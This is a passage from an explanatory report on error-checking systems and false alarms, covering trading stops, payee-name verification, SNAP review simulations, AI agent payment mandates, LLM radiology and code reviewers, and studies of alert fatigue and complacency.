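A hard stop at $4 billion would have cancelled the whole basket, but that limit is about 69 times the $58 million the trader meant to sell. If the trader had typed one zero too many and entered $580 million, the order would have passed the hard stop, and only the soft warnings could have caught it. A limit high enough for every legitimate order will miss most ordinary slips, so a bank needs both hard stops and soft warnings.

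The firm's soft stops had been weak for years. Internal auditors reported in 2020 that managers in part of its European share business did not monitor when traders overrode the stops. That November, a trader on the desk that later made the $444 billion error closed a pop-up warning that some orders would go out with a client's price limit. The warning was correct, because a software update had mistakenly applied such limits to the bank's own trades, but the trader realized this only when the orders were slow to go through. The trader said the pop-up appeared often because of problems with data and price limits, and such frequent warnings are a typical cause of alert fatigue.

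The strength of a hard stop depends on the rules about who can change it. On a Citigroup system that gives clients price quotes, traders changed the maximum size about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval. Only 31 of the changes were increases, but the traders had not known they needed permission.

Hard stops can also disrupt a correct order. In May 2018, a client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares to Citigroup from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff split the purchase into two and entered the first part, for 2 million shares, before the close. They noticed too late that the exchange had also rejected the sale. The unmatched purchase moved the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price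 moved back the next morning. The limit had worked as designed on each order, but the client intended the orders as a pair, and the monitoring software did not link them.

Another incident, at Citigroup in 2021, shows a checker failing silently. The firm's technology team switched off some duplicate controls, and a software bug also disabled the control that stopped repeated orders. A trading program then generated about 600 orders a second for the same stock, more than a million in all. The firm's monitors received no alert because the control that should have sent it was off, and the exchange noticed first.

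### Does this account belong to the person you named?

If a bank routes a transfer by account number alone, one wrong digit can send the money to a stranger. A payee-name check uses the name as a second indication of whom the payer meant to pay.

*Safety and efficiency through payment pre-validation* (Chamberlain, Ismail and colleagues, 2025) describes how pre-validation works. The payer enters a name and an account number, and the payer's bank sends them to the payee's bank or checks them against a central database. The bank usually has an answer within seconds, and the payer sees it before authorizing the transfer. In the European Union, the answer is match, close match, no match or verification not possible, according to the Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025). For a close match, the payer also sees the name on the account.

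The difficult part is deciding what counts as a close match. The Euro Banking Association's *Key Challenges for VOP Matching Checks* (2025) lists the EU regulation's examples, which include missing accents, different spellings of a name from another alphabet, and everyday names that differ from the formal ones. PKO Bank Polski's *Safer euro payments* (2026) gives a more specific rule, which treats small differences in punctuation, word order or company endings such as "GmbH" as a close match. A customer who types "Muller Bau" when the account belongs to "Müller Bau GmbH" should therefore see the full name and be able to confirm it. The Euro Banking Association's *Verification of Payee* explains that the payee's bank decides which answer to give and is liable for it, so two banks may treat the same difference differently.

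India's instant payment system instead leaves the comparison to the payer. Since June 2025, its apps have had to display the recipient's name exactly as the bank registered it, as Chamberlain and colleagues report. This resembles the milder of Adelman's two hospital checks. The European design is closer to the stricter one, because the computer has two statements to compare. The stricter check worked better in hospitals, but that result may not carry over to payments.

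A name check does not cover the amount, so it would not have helped the Citigroup trader. Its value against fraud depends on the kind of deception. If a criminal alters the account number on a real builder's invoice, the customer still means to pay the builder, and the check can reveal that the account belongs to someone else. But if the criminal persuades the customer to pay a named stranger, the payment matches the customer's intention, and the intention itself is mistaken. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2021) warned that criminals were coaching victims to ignore "no match" warnings, and might use a match to make a false story more convincing.

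### How well payee checks work

Britain's largest banks introduced the checks in 2020. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Specific Direction 17 (Confirmation of Payee)* (2026) puts current use at more than 320 payment providers and 2 million checks a day, while *Pay.UK publishes 2025 Annual Report* gives a daily figure above 2.7 million by the end of 2025. Claims for payments to the wrong account have fallen by 59 percent since the launch. There was no control group, but the checks target exactly this error, so they probably caused much of the drop. Losses from some types of fraud also fell by 20 to 40 percent, but it is harder to tell how much the checks contributed because banks were taking other measures against fraud in the same years.

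The checks became compulsory in the euro area on October 9, 2025. By April 2026, 2,768 providers had joined the European scheme, according to the European Payments Council's *EPC Update on Payment Schemes and VOP* (2026). In early results from Luxembourg, published in ABBL's *Verification of Payee consolidation in Europe and strong adoption in Luxembourg*, 60 percent of responses were "match", 19 percent "close match", 14 percent "no match" and 7 percent "not possible".

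Probably far fewer than 14 percent of transfers in Luxembourg were going to the wrong account. Most of these warnings were probably false alarms caused by how people and companies write their names. A French figure supports this. Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee* reports that 80 percent of 180 million transactions on one large network came back as a match or partial match in the first month, and that the checks had little effect on the number of transfers. If payers had abandoned most of the remaining fifth, the number would have dropped noticeably, so they must usually have corrected the details and tried again, or gone ahead anyway.

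Some of the warnings are clearly right. The Scottish Government's *ScotPayments Confirmation of Payee driving efficiency and fraud prevention* (2025) found that 12 percent of its "no match" results were for accounts that did not exist. The banks would have returned those payments anyway, so the benefit was about 60 hours of staff time saved in a year.

It is harder to establish how often payers go ahead despite a warning. In an older survey of just over 2,000 people for Lloyds Bank, which Finextra reported within a few years of the British launch, 8 percent admitted to paying without further checks after a warning that the details were not an exact match. Only 24 percent would have recognized a "no match" message as a sign of a possible scam. The true share who pay without checking could be higher than 8 percent, since people may not remember or admit to ignoring a warning.

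More recently, Australian Payments Plus' *Businesses come on board as Confirmation of Payee enters its second year* reported that customers of one institution abandoned more than 570,000 payments after a "no match" warning. Calculating an override rate would also require the total number of these warnings. More than 10,000 of the abandoned payments, about 2 percent, were to accounts on a list kept by an Australian financial crime body. The others could have been mistakes, scams not yet on the list, or correct payments that the warning scared people out of making. A survey for Latvia's central bank, published in Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service*, found that 68 percent of people had noticed the checks. Half of those people said the checks had helped prevent incorrect transfers, but this was their own judgment.

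KIR, a Polish payments company, points out that consumers still decide whether to pay after one of these warnings, and that warning them too often may make them less vigilant. Businesses that send payments in bulk may not see a warning. Under the rules for uploaded files in Convera's *Verification of Payee (VoP)*, a payment goes ahead automatically after a close match, or if no check was possible. This avoids thousands of questions about accents and the endings of company names, but it also means the money can leave without anyone looking at the name on the account.

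### Benefit payments: a simulation

Public agencies face a similar problem when they calculate benefits. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. Under a 2025 law, states whose payment errors reach 6 percent of benefits must pay part of the program's cost, starting in October 2027. Many states therefore want an experienced reviewer to check doubtful cases before they pay benefits.

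*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates three ways of choosing what to check. In the first, which many states already use, a statistical model ranks cases by their risk of error, and the reviewer has to find any error. In the second, a language model compares the applicant's documents with what the caseworker entered and flags specific differences, such as wages that don't match the pay stub. The third combines the first two.

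Flagging wages that don't match the pay stub checks intent, because the caseworker meant to copy the right figure. The model would also check for misapplied policy. In those cases the caseworker may have meant every entry, so the system would catch some mistakes as well as slips.

No language model read any case files for this study. Chohlas-Wood started with federal audits of real cases, in which the errors were already known, and generated flags at random according to these assumptions:

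- The AI flags 80 percent of the errors that are visible in the documents.
- Of all its flags, 80 percent point to a real error.
- A reviewer spends 5 minutes on a flag and corrects 80 percent of the real errors.
- Without a flag, a reviewer spends 10 minutes on each part of a case, such as earned income, and has a 50 percent chance of correcting whatever errors are there.

Twenty-seven jurisdictions started at or above the 6 percent threshold. The combined method brought 26 of them below it, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for AI flags alone. Where the combined method and risk scores alone both succeeded, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much of reviewers' time. This comparison does not include the cost of building or running the AI.

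Much of this advantage follows from the assumptions. For every 100 visible errors, the AI raises 80 correct flags and 20 false ones. Reviewers spend 500 minutes on these 100 flags and correct 64 errors, which is just under 8 minutes per correction. Most parts of a case contain no error, but an ordinary search would take 20 minutes per success even if every part searched had one.

The simulation may also overestimate the search time. It allows 20 minutes to check earned and unearned income, but Chohlas-Wood cites a state where experienced staff checked both in under 5. When he halved the search time, the cost ratio fell from 7 to 3.5. It might fall to around 2 at the pace of the state's staff, although quicker searches could miss more errors. The ratio also fell to 2.8 when he raised the success rate of ordinary searches from 50 to 80 percent. The combined method remained cheaper in most places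 in every variation he tried.

He kept the share of correct flags fixed, which may be the most doubtful assumption. On the real X-ray reports from Taiwan, fewer than a quarter of GPT-4o's flags were right when it worked alone. If 25 percent were right, reviewers would have to check 320 flags to correct the same 64 errors, at 25 minutes each. That could still take less time than searching without flags, but the advantage would be much smaller.

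The AI in the simulation also can't flag income that nobody reported. If an applicant leaves out a second job, the documents and the caseworker's entries still agree. This limit explains why the results differ between two states. In California, AI flags alone bring the error rate below 6 percent with about a tenth of the staff time that risk scores need. In Massachusetts, correcting every error the AI can detect still doesn't bring the rate below 6 percent. Risk scores can help there because a case may look risky even if its documents are consistent.

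Combining the methods doesn't fully solve this. To save time, reviewers in the main version check only the flagged items in a flagged case, so when a mistyped wage is flagged, the second job can go unnoticed. In another version, reviewers also search the unflagged items. That version brings all 27 jurisdictions below the threshold but usually costs more.

### Purchases by AI agents

A person who asks an AI agent to shop for them can record what they want before there is an order to check. Google's Agent Payments Protocol does this with digitally signed records called mandates. Google announced the protocol in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 organizations. Their support shows interest in the protocol, but it isn't evidence that people use it or that mandates prevent wrong purchases.

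In the original design, a user who is present signs a shopping cart showing the exact items and price. A user who will be away signs conditions in advance, such as allowing the agent to buy concert tickets when they go on sale, up to a certain price. The companies handling the payment can then compare the purchase with the signed record.

A signature can prove that the user approved these terms and that nobody has changed them since, which is better evidence of intent than most checkers have. Cryptography can verify the signature, and a fixed rule can compare a price with a limit. AI is needed only for vaguer conditions, such as whether two seats are "close to the stage".

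The weak point is turning what the user wants into the mandate they sign. Suppose someone tells an agent to buy two tickets for up to $200, meaning $200 in total. The agent drafts a mandate for two tickets at up to $200 each, and the user signs it without noticing. If the agent then pays $380, the purchase matches the mandate and passes the check. The Citigroup trader confused a total with a number of units in much the same way, and signing that order would only have confirmed the $444 billion. A mandate that displayed "up to $400 in total" just above the signature would give the user a better chance of noticing the mistake.

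## How many false alarms a checker can afford

Someone has to look at every flag a checker raises, and people who get too many, like the Citigroup trader with 711 warnings, may not read them. When errors are rare, most flags can be false alarms even if the checker almost never flags good work.

### Why most flags can be wrong

At the rate of left-right errors that Weng and colleagues found in Taiwan, 120 of 10,000 radiology reports would contain an error. A checker with 90 percent recall would catch 108 of them. If the checker also had 95 percent specificity, it would wrongly flag 5 percent of the other 9,880 reports, or 494. Only 108 of its 602 flags (18 percent) would be right.

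| Specificity | Errors caught, out of 120 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 108 | 494 | 18% |
| 99% | 108 | 99 | 52% |
| 99.9% | 108 | 10 | 92% |

For a base rate *b*, recall *r* and specificity *s*, the general formula is:

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *s*))

The top of the fraction is the share of all reports that the checker flags correctly, and the bottom adds the share it flags by mistake. When errors are rare, specificity affects precision far more than recall does. A checker with 99 percent specificity and perfect recall would have a precision of 55 percent, barely better than the 52 percent in the table. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (Kim, Lee and colleagues) cites a test of GPT-4 on 10,000 real reports in which only 6 percent of the flags were right, even though the model's specificity was good.

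In an artificial test like Weng and colleagues', where half the reports contained an error, the checker in the top row would have a precision of 95 percent instead of 18 percent.

Precision also falls when people make fewer errors. If the radiologists halve their errors to 60, the checker with 99 percent specificity catches 54 and still raises about 99 false alarms, so its precision drops from 52 to 35 percent. A checker that teaches people to avoid slips therefore makes its own flags less reliable, and a fall in precision doesn't necessarily mean the software has got worse.

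### When a flag is worth raising

A flag that is probably wrong can still be worth raising if a correct one saves enough. Trębacz and colleagues published a formula for this trade-off in OpenAI's code reviewer. In shorter notation, the expected value of a flag is:

*p* × *Cs* − *Cv* − (1 − *p*) × *Cf*

Here *p* is the chance that the flag is right, *Cs* is the loss that a correct flag prevents, and *Cv* is the time and effort of looking at the flag. The person spends *Cv* whether or not the flag is right, because they have to look to find out. *Cf* is the further harm of a false alarm, such as broken concentration or a developer introducing an error into a correct line of code.

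The flag is worth raising if this value is above zero. Multiplying out the last term gives *p* × *Cs* − *Cv* − *Cf* + *p* × *Cf* > 0. Collecting the terms with *p* on one side gives *p*(*Cs* + *Cf*) > *Cv* + *Cf*, so the condition is:

*p* > (*Cv* + *Cf*) / (*Cs* + *Cf*)

Suppose a correct flag saves 60 minutes of later work, looking at any flag takes 3 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 5. Raising a flag then saves time on average if its chance of being correct is above 8/65, or about 12 percent, so the checker should raise flags even if seven out of eight are false alarms.

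Suppose a correct flag saves only 2 minutes, perhaps because the error is a misspelling that every reader would understand. The threshold becomes 8/7, or 114 percent, which no flag can reach. Even a flag that is certain to be right loses a minute, since it takes 3 minutes to look at and saves 2. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook, which a reviewer may do better to leave alone.

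For a serious error the threshold is very low. If catching a wrong-side report saves 600 minutes, a flag is worth raising when the probability of an error is just 1.3 percent. Taken literally, the formula would justify sending a radiologist a very large number of wrong-side warnings, because it values each flag separately, as if the radiologist would read the hundredth as carefully as the first. To account for alert fatigue, a designer has to include in *Cf* the value lost when people skip later flags because of a false alarm. This makes *Cf* the hardest of the time losses to estimate, and the 5 minutes in the example is probably too low.

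### A stricter threshold or a better checker

A designer can reduce false alarms in two ways, by making the checker more reluctant to raise a flag or by making it better at telling errors from good work. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar, measures the two separately.

If a checker gives every report a suspicion score, reports with an error will tend to score higher than reports without one, but the two groups' scores will overlap. The distance between the groups' average scores, in standard deviations, is called *d*′ ("d-prime") and measures how well the checker tells the groups apart. The checker flags any report that scores above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the checker miss more errors, while a larger *d*′ allows the designer to reduce both.

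If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a checker with 90 percent recall and 95 percent specificity has a *d*′ of about 2.9. The table below shows the same checker at different thresholds. The time saved is calculated using the same values of 60, 3 and 5 minutes.

| Specificity | Errors caught, out of 120 | False alarms | Precision | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 108 | 494 | 18% | 37 hours |
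| 99% | 87 | 99 | 47% | 69 hours |
| 99.9% | 52 | 10 | 84% | 48 hours |

The strictest setting has the best precision but saves less time than the middle one, because it misses more than half of the errors. A buyer who compares products on precision alone could choose the wrong setting. The designer would need a better checker, with a *d*′ of about 3.6, to reach 99 percent specificity while keeping recall at 90 percent.

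This checker works best when it flags every report with at least a 12 percent chance of containing an error, the threshold from the cost calculation. Its specificity is then about 98.9 percent and its overall precision about 45 percent. Overall precision is much higher than 12 percent because the threshold applies to the least certain flag, and most flags are more certain. A product with an average precision of 18 percent may therefore still raise many flags that cost more than they save.

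OpenAI's reviewer shows both kinds of change. Trębacz and colleagues moved it between high precision and high recall by changing its instructions, from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to "share as many findings as possible". GPT-5.1-Codex, a later model, improved on GPT-5 in both precision and recall, so it was better at telling real problems from false ones. In another test, the reviewer caught many of the known serious bugs with a small computing budget, and a larger budget mostly reduced false alarms and improved calibration. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A designer needs it to apply the 12 percent rule, because a poorly calibrated model that is 12 percent confident may be right far more or less often than that.

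*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) recommends letting users adjust the sensitivity of static analysis tools, which look for faults in code without running it. Toolmakers want to find every problem, while users may prefer fewer false alarms. This setting would let each team choose its own threshold, but it can't make the tool better at telling real faults from false alarms.

### A second pass over the flags

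A second look at each flag might improve discrimination. Kim and colleagues tested this idea on 1,000 reports from a public database of intensive care records, with 250 each from X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI. They inserted no errors, and left out reports that physicians had already marked as erroneous. They compared three arrangements:

- **Single prompt:** OpenAI's o3 model reads the whole report, looks for errors and rules out false alarms, all in one step.
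- **Cleaned text:** a much cheaper model first extracts the findings and impression, and o3 then does the same job on those.
- **Cleaned text with verifier:** after the same cleaning, o3 looks for errors in one step and rechecks each candidate in another.

Two physicians screened the flags, and two radiologists made the final decisions.

| Arrangement | Real errors found | False alarms | Precision | Model cost per 1,000 reports |
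|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 12 | 179 | 6.3% | $9.72 |
| Cleaned text | 13 | 151 | 7.9% | $6.85 |
| Cleaned text with verifier | 14 | 74 | 15.9% | $5.57 |

Precision more than doubled, and the number of errors found did not fall. The model cost fell by 43 percent, but people's time accounted for nearly all of the expense. An earlier version of the study, *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), assumed a fee of $3 for each flagged report that a person reviewed. On that assumption, the total cost fell by 54 percent, from about $586 to $270 per 1,000 reports. The real saving may be smaller, since the remaining false alarms are harder to judge and may take longer to review.

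Nobody read the reports that the models passed, so the share of all errors that each arrangement caught is unknown. The counts of 12, 13 and 14 are also too small to rule out a modest loss of recall. On two other sets of 300 chest X-ray reports, precision rose to 13.3 and 10.5 percent, but each set had only two confirmed errors.

The cleaning step removed false alarms caused by material outside the findings and impression. For example, with the single prompt, the model treated two legitimate dates of earlier scans as a contradiction. Other false alarms came from comparing statements about different things. One report noted no masses in the low pelvis but metastases in the pelvic bones. A model that matches words may call this a contradiction, but one that rereads the full report can recognize that the first statement is about soft tissue and the second is about bone.

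Kim and colleagues credit the verifier with removing false alarms of this second kind, but their counts leave its contribution unclear. The verifier ran on 88 candidates, and people then reviewed 88 flags. The two numbers also match in the smaller sets, at 15 and 19. If these counts are right, the verifier rejected nothing, and the improvement came from giving o3 a different prompt that asked only for errors. The researchers may also have recorded the wrong number of candidates. The comparison still supports the arrangement as a whole, but it is weak evidence that the verifier caused the improvement. The choice of model also mattered, since the same arrangement had a precision of only 8.1 percent with the smaller o4-mini in place of o3.

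A verifier can also reject correct flags. The one in this study was told to accept an error only if every trained radiologist would agree, and "NEVER" to count a difference between the report and the patient's history. A report that puts a fracture on the left throughout, when the request was for the right, would therefore pass. Phillips's report with the wrong side throughout is an error of this kind. The model looking for errors would have missed the conflict too, because the cleaning step would already have removed the history. Requiring unanimity could also exclude real but arguable errors, much as the strictness of the review changed the error count in the census of AI scribes. If the same model misreads a passage both times, it may reject a correct flag or confirm a false one.

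In the earlier example, removing a false alarm saves 8 minutes, the 3 spent looking and the 5 of further harm. Removing a correct flag loses 57 minutes, the 60 the flag would have saved minus the 3 spent looking. By this rough estimate, a second pass is worthwhile if it removes more than about seven false alarms for each correct flag it removes, before counting the resources it uses.

### The 30 percent rule

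Makers of bug-finding tools had to deal with false alarms long before language models. In the LWN discussion of Sashiko, the commenter pm215 summarizes advice from the team behind Coverity, a commercial program that scans source code for bugs. The team considered a false alarm rate above 30 percent definitely bad and aimed for less than 20 percent. When it had to choose between finding more bugs and raising fewer false alarms, it chose fewer false alarms. The first few reports matter most, because users who find them wrong dismiss the whole tool, and an obviously stupid false alarm does particular damage.

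The team found that people start to ignore the tool when more than 30 percent of its warnings are false. Real bugs get lost among the false ones, and users who have stopped trusting the tool dismiss complicated but correct warnings as false without investigating, which lowers their trust further. Users can therefore overcount false alarms by including correct warnings they didn't understand.

The 30 percent is a share of flags, so the rule requires a precision of at least 70 percent. With 120 errors in 10,000 reports and 90 percent recall, the checker could raise at most 46 false alarms, a specificity of about 99.5 percent. Kim and colleagues' best arrangement had 84 percent false alarms, far above the 30 percent limit, and they consider it too noisy for a busy department.

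This seems to conflict with the earlier calculation, in which the best setting had a precision of only 45 percent. Lost trust can account for the difference. Suppose the designer counts each false alarm as a loss of 30 minutes instead of 5, to include the harm from correct flags that people later ignore because of it. The threshold for raising a flag then rises from 12 to 37 percent. At that threshold, the checker with a *d*′ of 2.9 has a precision of about 72 percent, which just satisfies the Coverity rule, but it catches only 67 of the 120 errors instead of about 88.

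The 30 percent limit comes from experience with one kind of product, and nobody has shown that it applies to hospitals or banks. It doesn't fit every code reviewer either. Stoakes judged about half of Sashiko's comments valid, yet kernel developers kept using it.

The commenter pbonzini says he can tolerate more false alarms from a tool that can look up related code and interpret variable names than from Coverity. Even a false alarm can show that the code needs a comment. Another commenter, khim, argues that language models raise surprisingly few false alarms if a flag counts as false only when the code is obviously fine.

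In reply to pbonzini, pm215 argues that the type of tool makes no difference. The developer still has to work out what the report is suggesting, establish that it is wrong and dismiss it. A more capable tool might raise fewer false alarms, but if it doesn't, it wastes just as much time.

The threshold formula covers both arguments, because an explanation can change both the time it takes to check a flag and the harm a false alarm does. If a clear explanation cuts the checking time from 3 minutes to 1, the threshold falls from 12 to 9 percent. But a fluent explanation can also make a false alarm more convincing, as iabervon pointed out. If that raises the average harm of a false alarm from 5 minutes to 15, the threshold doubles to 24 percent. Richer explanations therefore make more false alarms tolerable only if they help people reject the wrong flags as well as understand the right ones.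 Kim and colleagues displayed the model's reason beside each flag but did not test whether this made reviewers faster or more accurate.

### Correct flags that nobody has time for

Even when very few of a checker's flags are false alarms, people may not have time to investigate them all. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, uses the company's Claude models to find security flaws in widely used software. A security flaw isn't always a departure from what the programmer meant, but someone has to investigate it in the same way.

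Anthropic (2026) gives these counts for open-source software on its disclosure dashboard, as of November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by the maintainers | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94 percent of what they reviewed, so precision was not the main obstacle at that stage. But they had reviewed only a sixth of the candidates, and Anthropic lacked the capacity to report many of the confirmed flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human validation as the company's bottleneck. Better models can make this kind of backlog worse, and the same announcement reports that language models went from finding under 20 percent of the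 flaws in one benchmark at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026.

The maintainers have a backlog too. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity adds that the models produced nearly 12,000 new findings between early September and early November, while the number marked fixed rose by 15.

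These figures somewhat exaggerate the problem. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that Anthropic's higher count of 629 patches includes fixes by maintainers who never replied to the report, and that VulnCheck itself sells vulnerability data. Many of the reports were also recent, and patches take time. Still, even by the higher count, only about one in eight of the reported flaws had been patched.

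Some of the 4,866 are false alarms. Of the 5,087 reports on Anthropic's dashboard, 3,225 went to maintainers without an independent check, and Anthropic warns that these may contain false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, had published 34 such reports by early November. He had rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to judge nine. Precision among the 25 he had judged was 24 percent, although some of the rejected reports may describe ordinary bugs.

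A correct flag can also be worthless. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the 94 percent includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix. In the cost formula, *Cs* is close to zero for these findings, so sending them is a net loss.

When people have limited time to examine flags, a good threshold can make up for a weaker checker. Suppose a department can examine only 100 flags for every 10,000 reports. The checker with 90 percent recall and 99 percent specificity would raise 207 flags, and examining a random 100 of them would catch about 52 errors. The weaker checker with a *d*′ of 2.9, at its strictest setting, would also catch 52, but with only 62 flags. Sorting the better checker's flags so that people see the most likely and most serious errors first would help even more.

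### Ways to cut the load

Sorting by severity is the most direct way to use limited time, because it gives each kind of error its own threshold. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as ordinary public issues, reserving its private security process for serious ones. But sorting depends on accurate ratings, which barely help anyone decide what to read first if nearly every flaw is marked urgent. Cornelißen repeats a finding that Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

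Batching holds back less urgent flags and delivers them together. Kim and colleagues propose near-immediate alerts for emergency and intensive care scans, alerts before discharge for other hospital patients, and batches before the next appointment for outpatients. This reduces interruptions, but someone still has to read every flag. It also suits intent checks less well than other checks, because a radiologist can answer "did you mean left?" in seconds while the image is open, but a week later she may have to find the image and look again.

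A checker can raise fewer flags by dropping whole categories of them. *Beyond Benchmarks* suggests that toolmakers publish the false alarm rate for each rule, so that users can switch off the rules with the highest rates if those warnings aren't critical to their project. The Coverity team gave up some kinds of analysis because users couldn't understand the warnings. But the checker then misses every error in a dropped category, including the obvious ones, whereas a higher threshold would keep the most certain flags.

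A project can also limit who receives the flags while it finds out how many are false alarms. The developers of ext4, a Linux file system, first sent Sashiko's reviews only to the patch's author and the maintainer. According to an email in the thread that Kozlowski started, they decided the false alarm rate was low enough and asked for the reviews to go to the whole mailing list.

Hard stops keep people from dismissing the most serious flags along with the rest, though they don't reduce the number of flags. They are worth using only if people would otherwise override correct warnings. Suppose people wrongly dismiss 10 percent of correct soft stops, and a hard stop delays a correct action by an extra two hours. For an error that would waste 60 minutes, a hard stop saves an average of 6 minutes when the flag is right and loses 120 when it is wrong, so the flag would need a more than 95 percent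 chance of being right. For an error that would waste 10,000 minutes, about a month of full-time work, the average saving is 1,000 minutes and the flag needs only an 11 percent chance of being right. Hard stops are therefore best kept for errors on the scale of the $444 billion order.

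## Whether people stay careful when a machine checks their work

Fewer false alarms make people more willing to act on a checker's flags. They may also make people more willing to skip their own check when there is no flag.

### Acting on flags and relaxing without them

In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to do what an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to do nothing when there is no alert. A radiologist complies if she looks at the image again because the checker flagged the word "right" in her report. She relies on the checker if she signs a report without rereading it because no flag appeared.

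In theory, people's compliance with a checker's flags should depend on its precision, and their reliance on it to catch errors should depend on the share of unflagged items that are free of error. When errors are rare, that share is high for almost any checker. If a checker with 90 percent recall and 99 percent specificity screens 10,000 radiology reports, 120 of which contain errors, it leaves 9,793 unflagged, and only 12 of those contain an error. But 98.8 percent of the reports would be fine without a checker, so a radiologist learns very little from daily experience about how much she can safely leave to it.

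*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether false alarms damage only compliance and misses only reliance. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to follow a drifting target while watching a gauge, and pressed a button when the gauge's value left a permitted range. Checking the range took some mental arithmetic. Three of the four groups had an aid that spoke a warning when it detected a problem with the gauge. One aid was always right. The other two were right in 60 percent of the 80 trials, but one tended to give false alarms and the other tended to miss problems. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

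| Aid | Problems caught, out of 40 | False alarms, out of 40 normal trials | Average response to a real problem the aid caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40 | 0 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 0.37 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 1.69 seconds |

Students whose aid sometimes missed problems reacted to its warnings as fast as students with a perfect aid. They stopped relying on it, though, and watched the gauge themselves. They overlooked only 5 percent of the problems it missed, but they followed the target less well.

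False alarms damaged both responses. Students took about four times as long to react to a correct warning, and still went along with 35 percent of the false ones. They also did worse at the joystick task when the aid was silent, probably because they no longer trusted it to warn them and kept looking at the gauge. They detected problems less accurately than students who had no aid. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms could lower a person's trust in everything the aid does, because a false alarm is obvious at once while a miss may go unnoticed.

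Lower reliance was a disadvantage in this experiment because the students had a second task to do. A radiologist who relies less on a checker keeps rereading her reports. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites a study in which false alarms helped, because people who ignored an unreliable system suffered less when it missed something. Raising a checker's precision may therefore reduce alert fatigue but increase complacency.

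Unlike most radiologists, the students also had the advantage of finding out about every miss, because the screen flashed green or red after every trial.

### The arithmetic of complacency

Suppose an author makes 100 slips and catches 80 of them on rereading. A checker that catches 60 percent of the remaining 20 leaves 8. If the author then rereads less carefully and catches only 50, the checker catches 30 of the other 50 and leaves 20, as many as there were without a checker.

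This limit follows from the earlier formula, in which a checker with recall *r* stops helping once people miss 1/(1 − *r*) times as many errors as before. With 30 percent recall, the checker would stop helping once this author's catch rate fell from 80 to 71 percent. With 80 percent recall, the author could stop rereading altogether and the record would have no more errors than it did without the checker, as long as the checker kept working.

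The calculation assumes that the author and the checker miss slips independently, so the checker catches the same share of slips whether or not the author noticed them. Suppose instead that 60 of the 100 slips are easy and 40 are hard, and that the checker catches every easy one and no hard ones. Its recall is still 60 percent. A careful author catches all 60 easy slips and 20 of the hard ones, so the checker adds nothing and 20 slips get through. If the author relaxes and catches only 40 easy slips and 10 hard ones, the checker catches the other 20 easy ones, but 30 hard ones get through, which is 10 more than the careful author missed without a checker.

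Conversely, a checker that is good at finding exactly what the author overlooks could catch all 20 of the remaining slips. Recall measured on all errors can't distinguish these cases, which is a reason to test checkers on errors that people have already missed, as Gushchin did with kernel bugs.

### Writers with a spelling checker

The information systems professor Dennis Galletta had students edit a one-page business letter, half of them with Microsoft Word's spelling and grammar checker switched on. According to early results reported in the San Mateo Daily Journal, students with higher verbal scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, averaged 5 errors without the software and 16 with it, while those with lower scores averaged 12.3 without it and 17 with it.

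The full experiment had 65 students and separated the two responses. The letter contained five errors that Word flagged, five correct passages that it flagged as errors, and five errors that it missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out". The software helped students correct the errors it flagged, and on these the weaker writers caught up with the stronger ones. But both groups also followed the false flags and made correct text worse. The stronger writers left nearly twice as many of the missed errors uncorrected as similar students working without the software, which eliminated their advantage.

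This is direct evidence about a checker, but one that looks for spelling and grammar errors rather than departures from what the writer meant. The letter was also a harsher test than ordinary work, since Word missed half of the real errors and half of its flags were wrong.

By the formula, if people leave twice as many errors for the checker, it has to catch more than half of them for the record to improve. RadCLARE, with 86 percent recall in its test, would easily meet that threshold, but the fact-by-fact methods for finding omissions in clinical notes, which caught 25 to 37 percent, would not. This may be too pessimistic about weak checkers, because people could learn to rely on them less. The students in the gauge experiment did, but they got feedback after every trial.

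### Mammograms without a prompt

Older software for reading mammograms (breast X-rays) marks places that might be cancer and leaves the diagnosis to the user. Like an intent checker, it shows the user either a mark or nothing, but it provides a second reading of the X-ray rather than a check of the user's intent.

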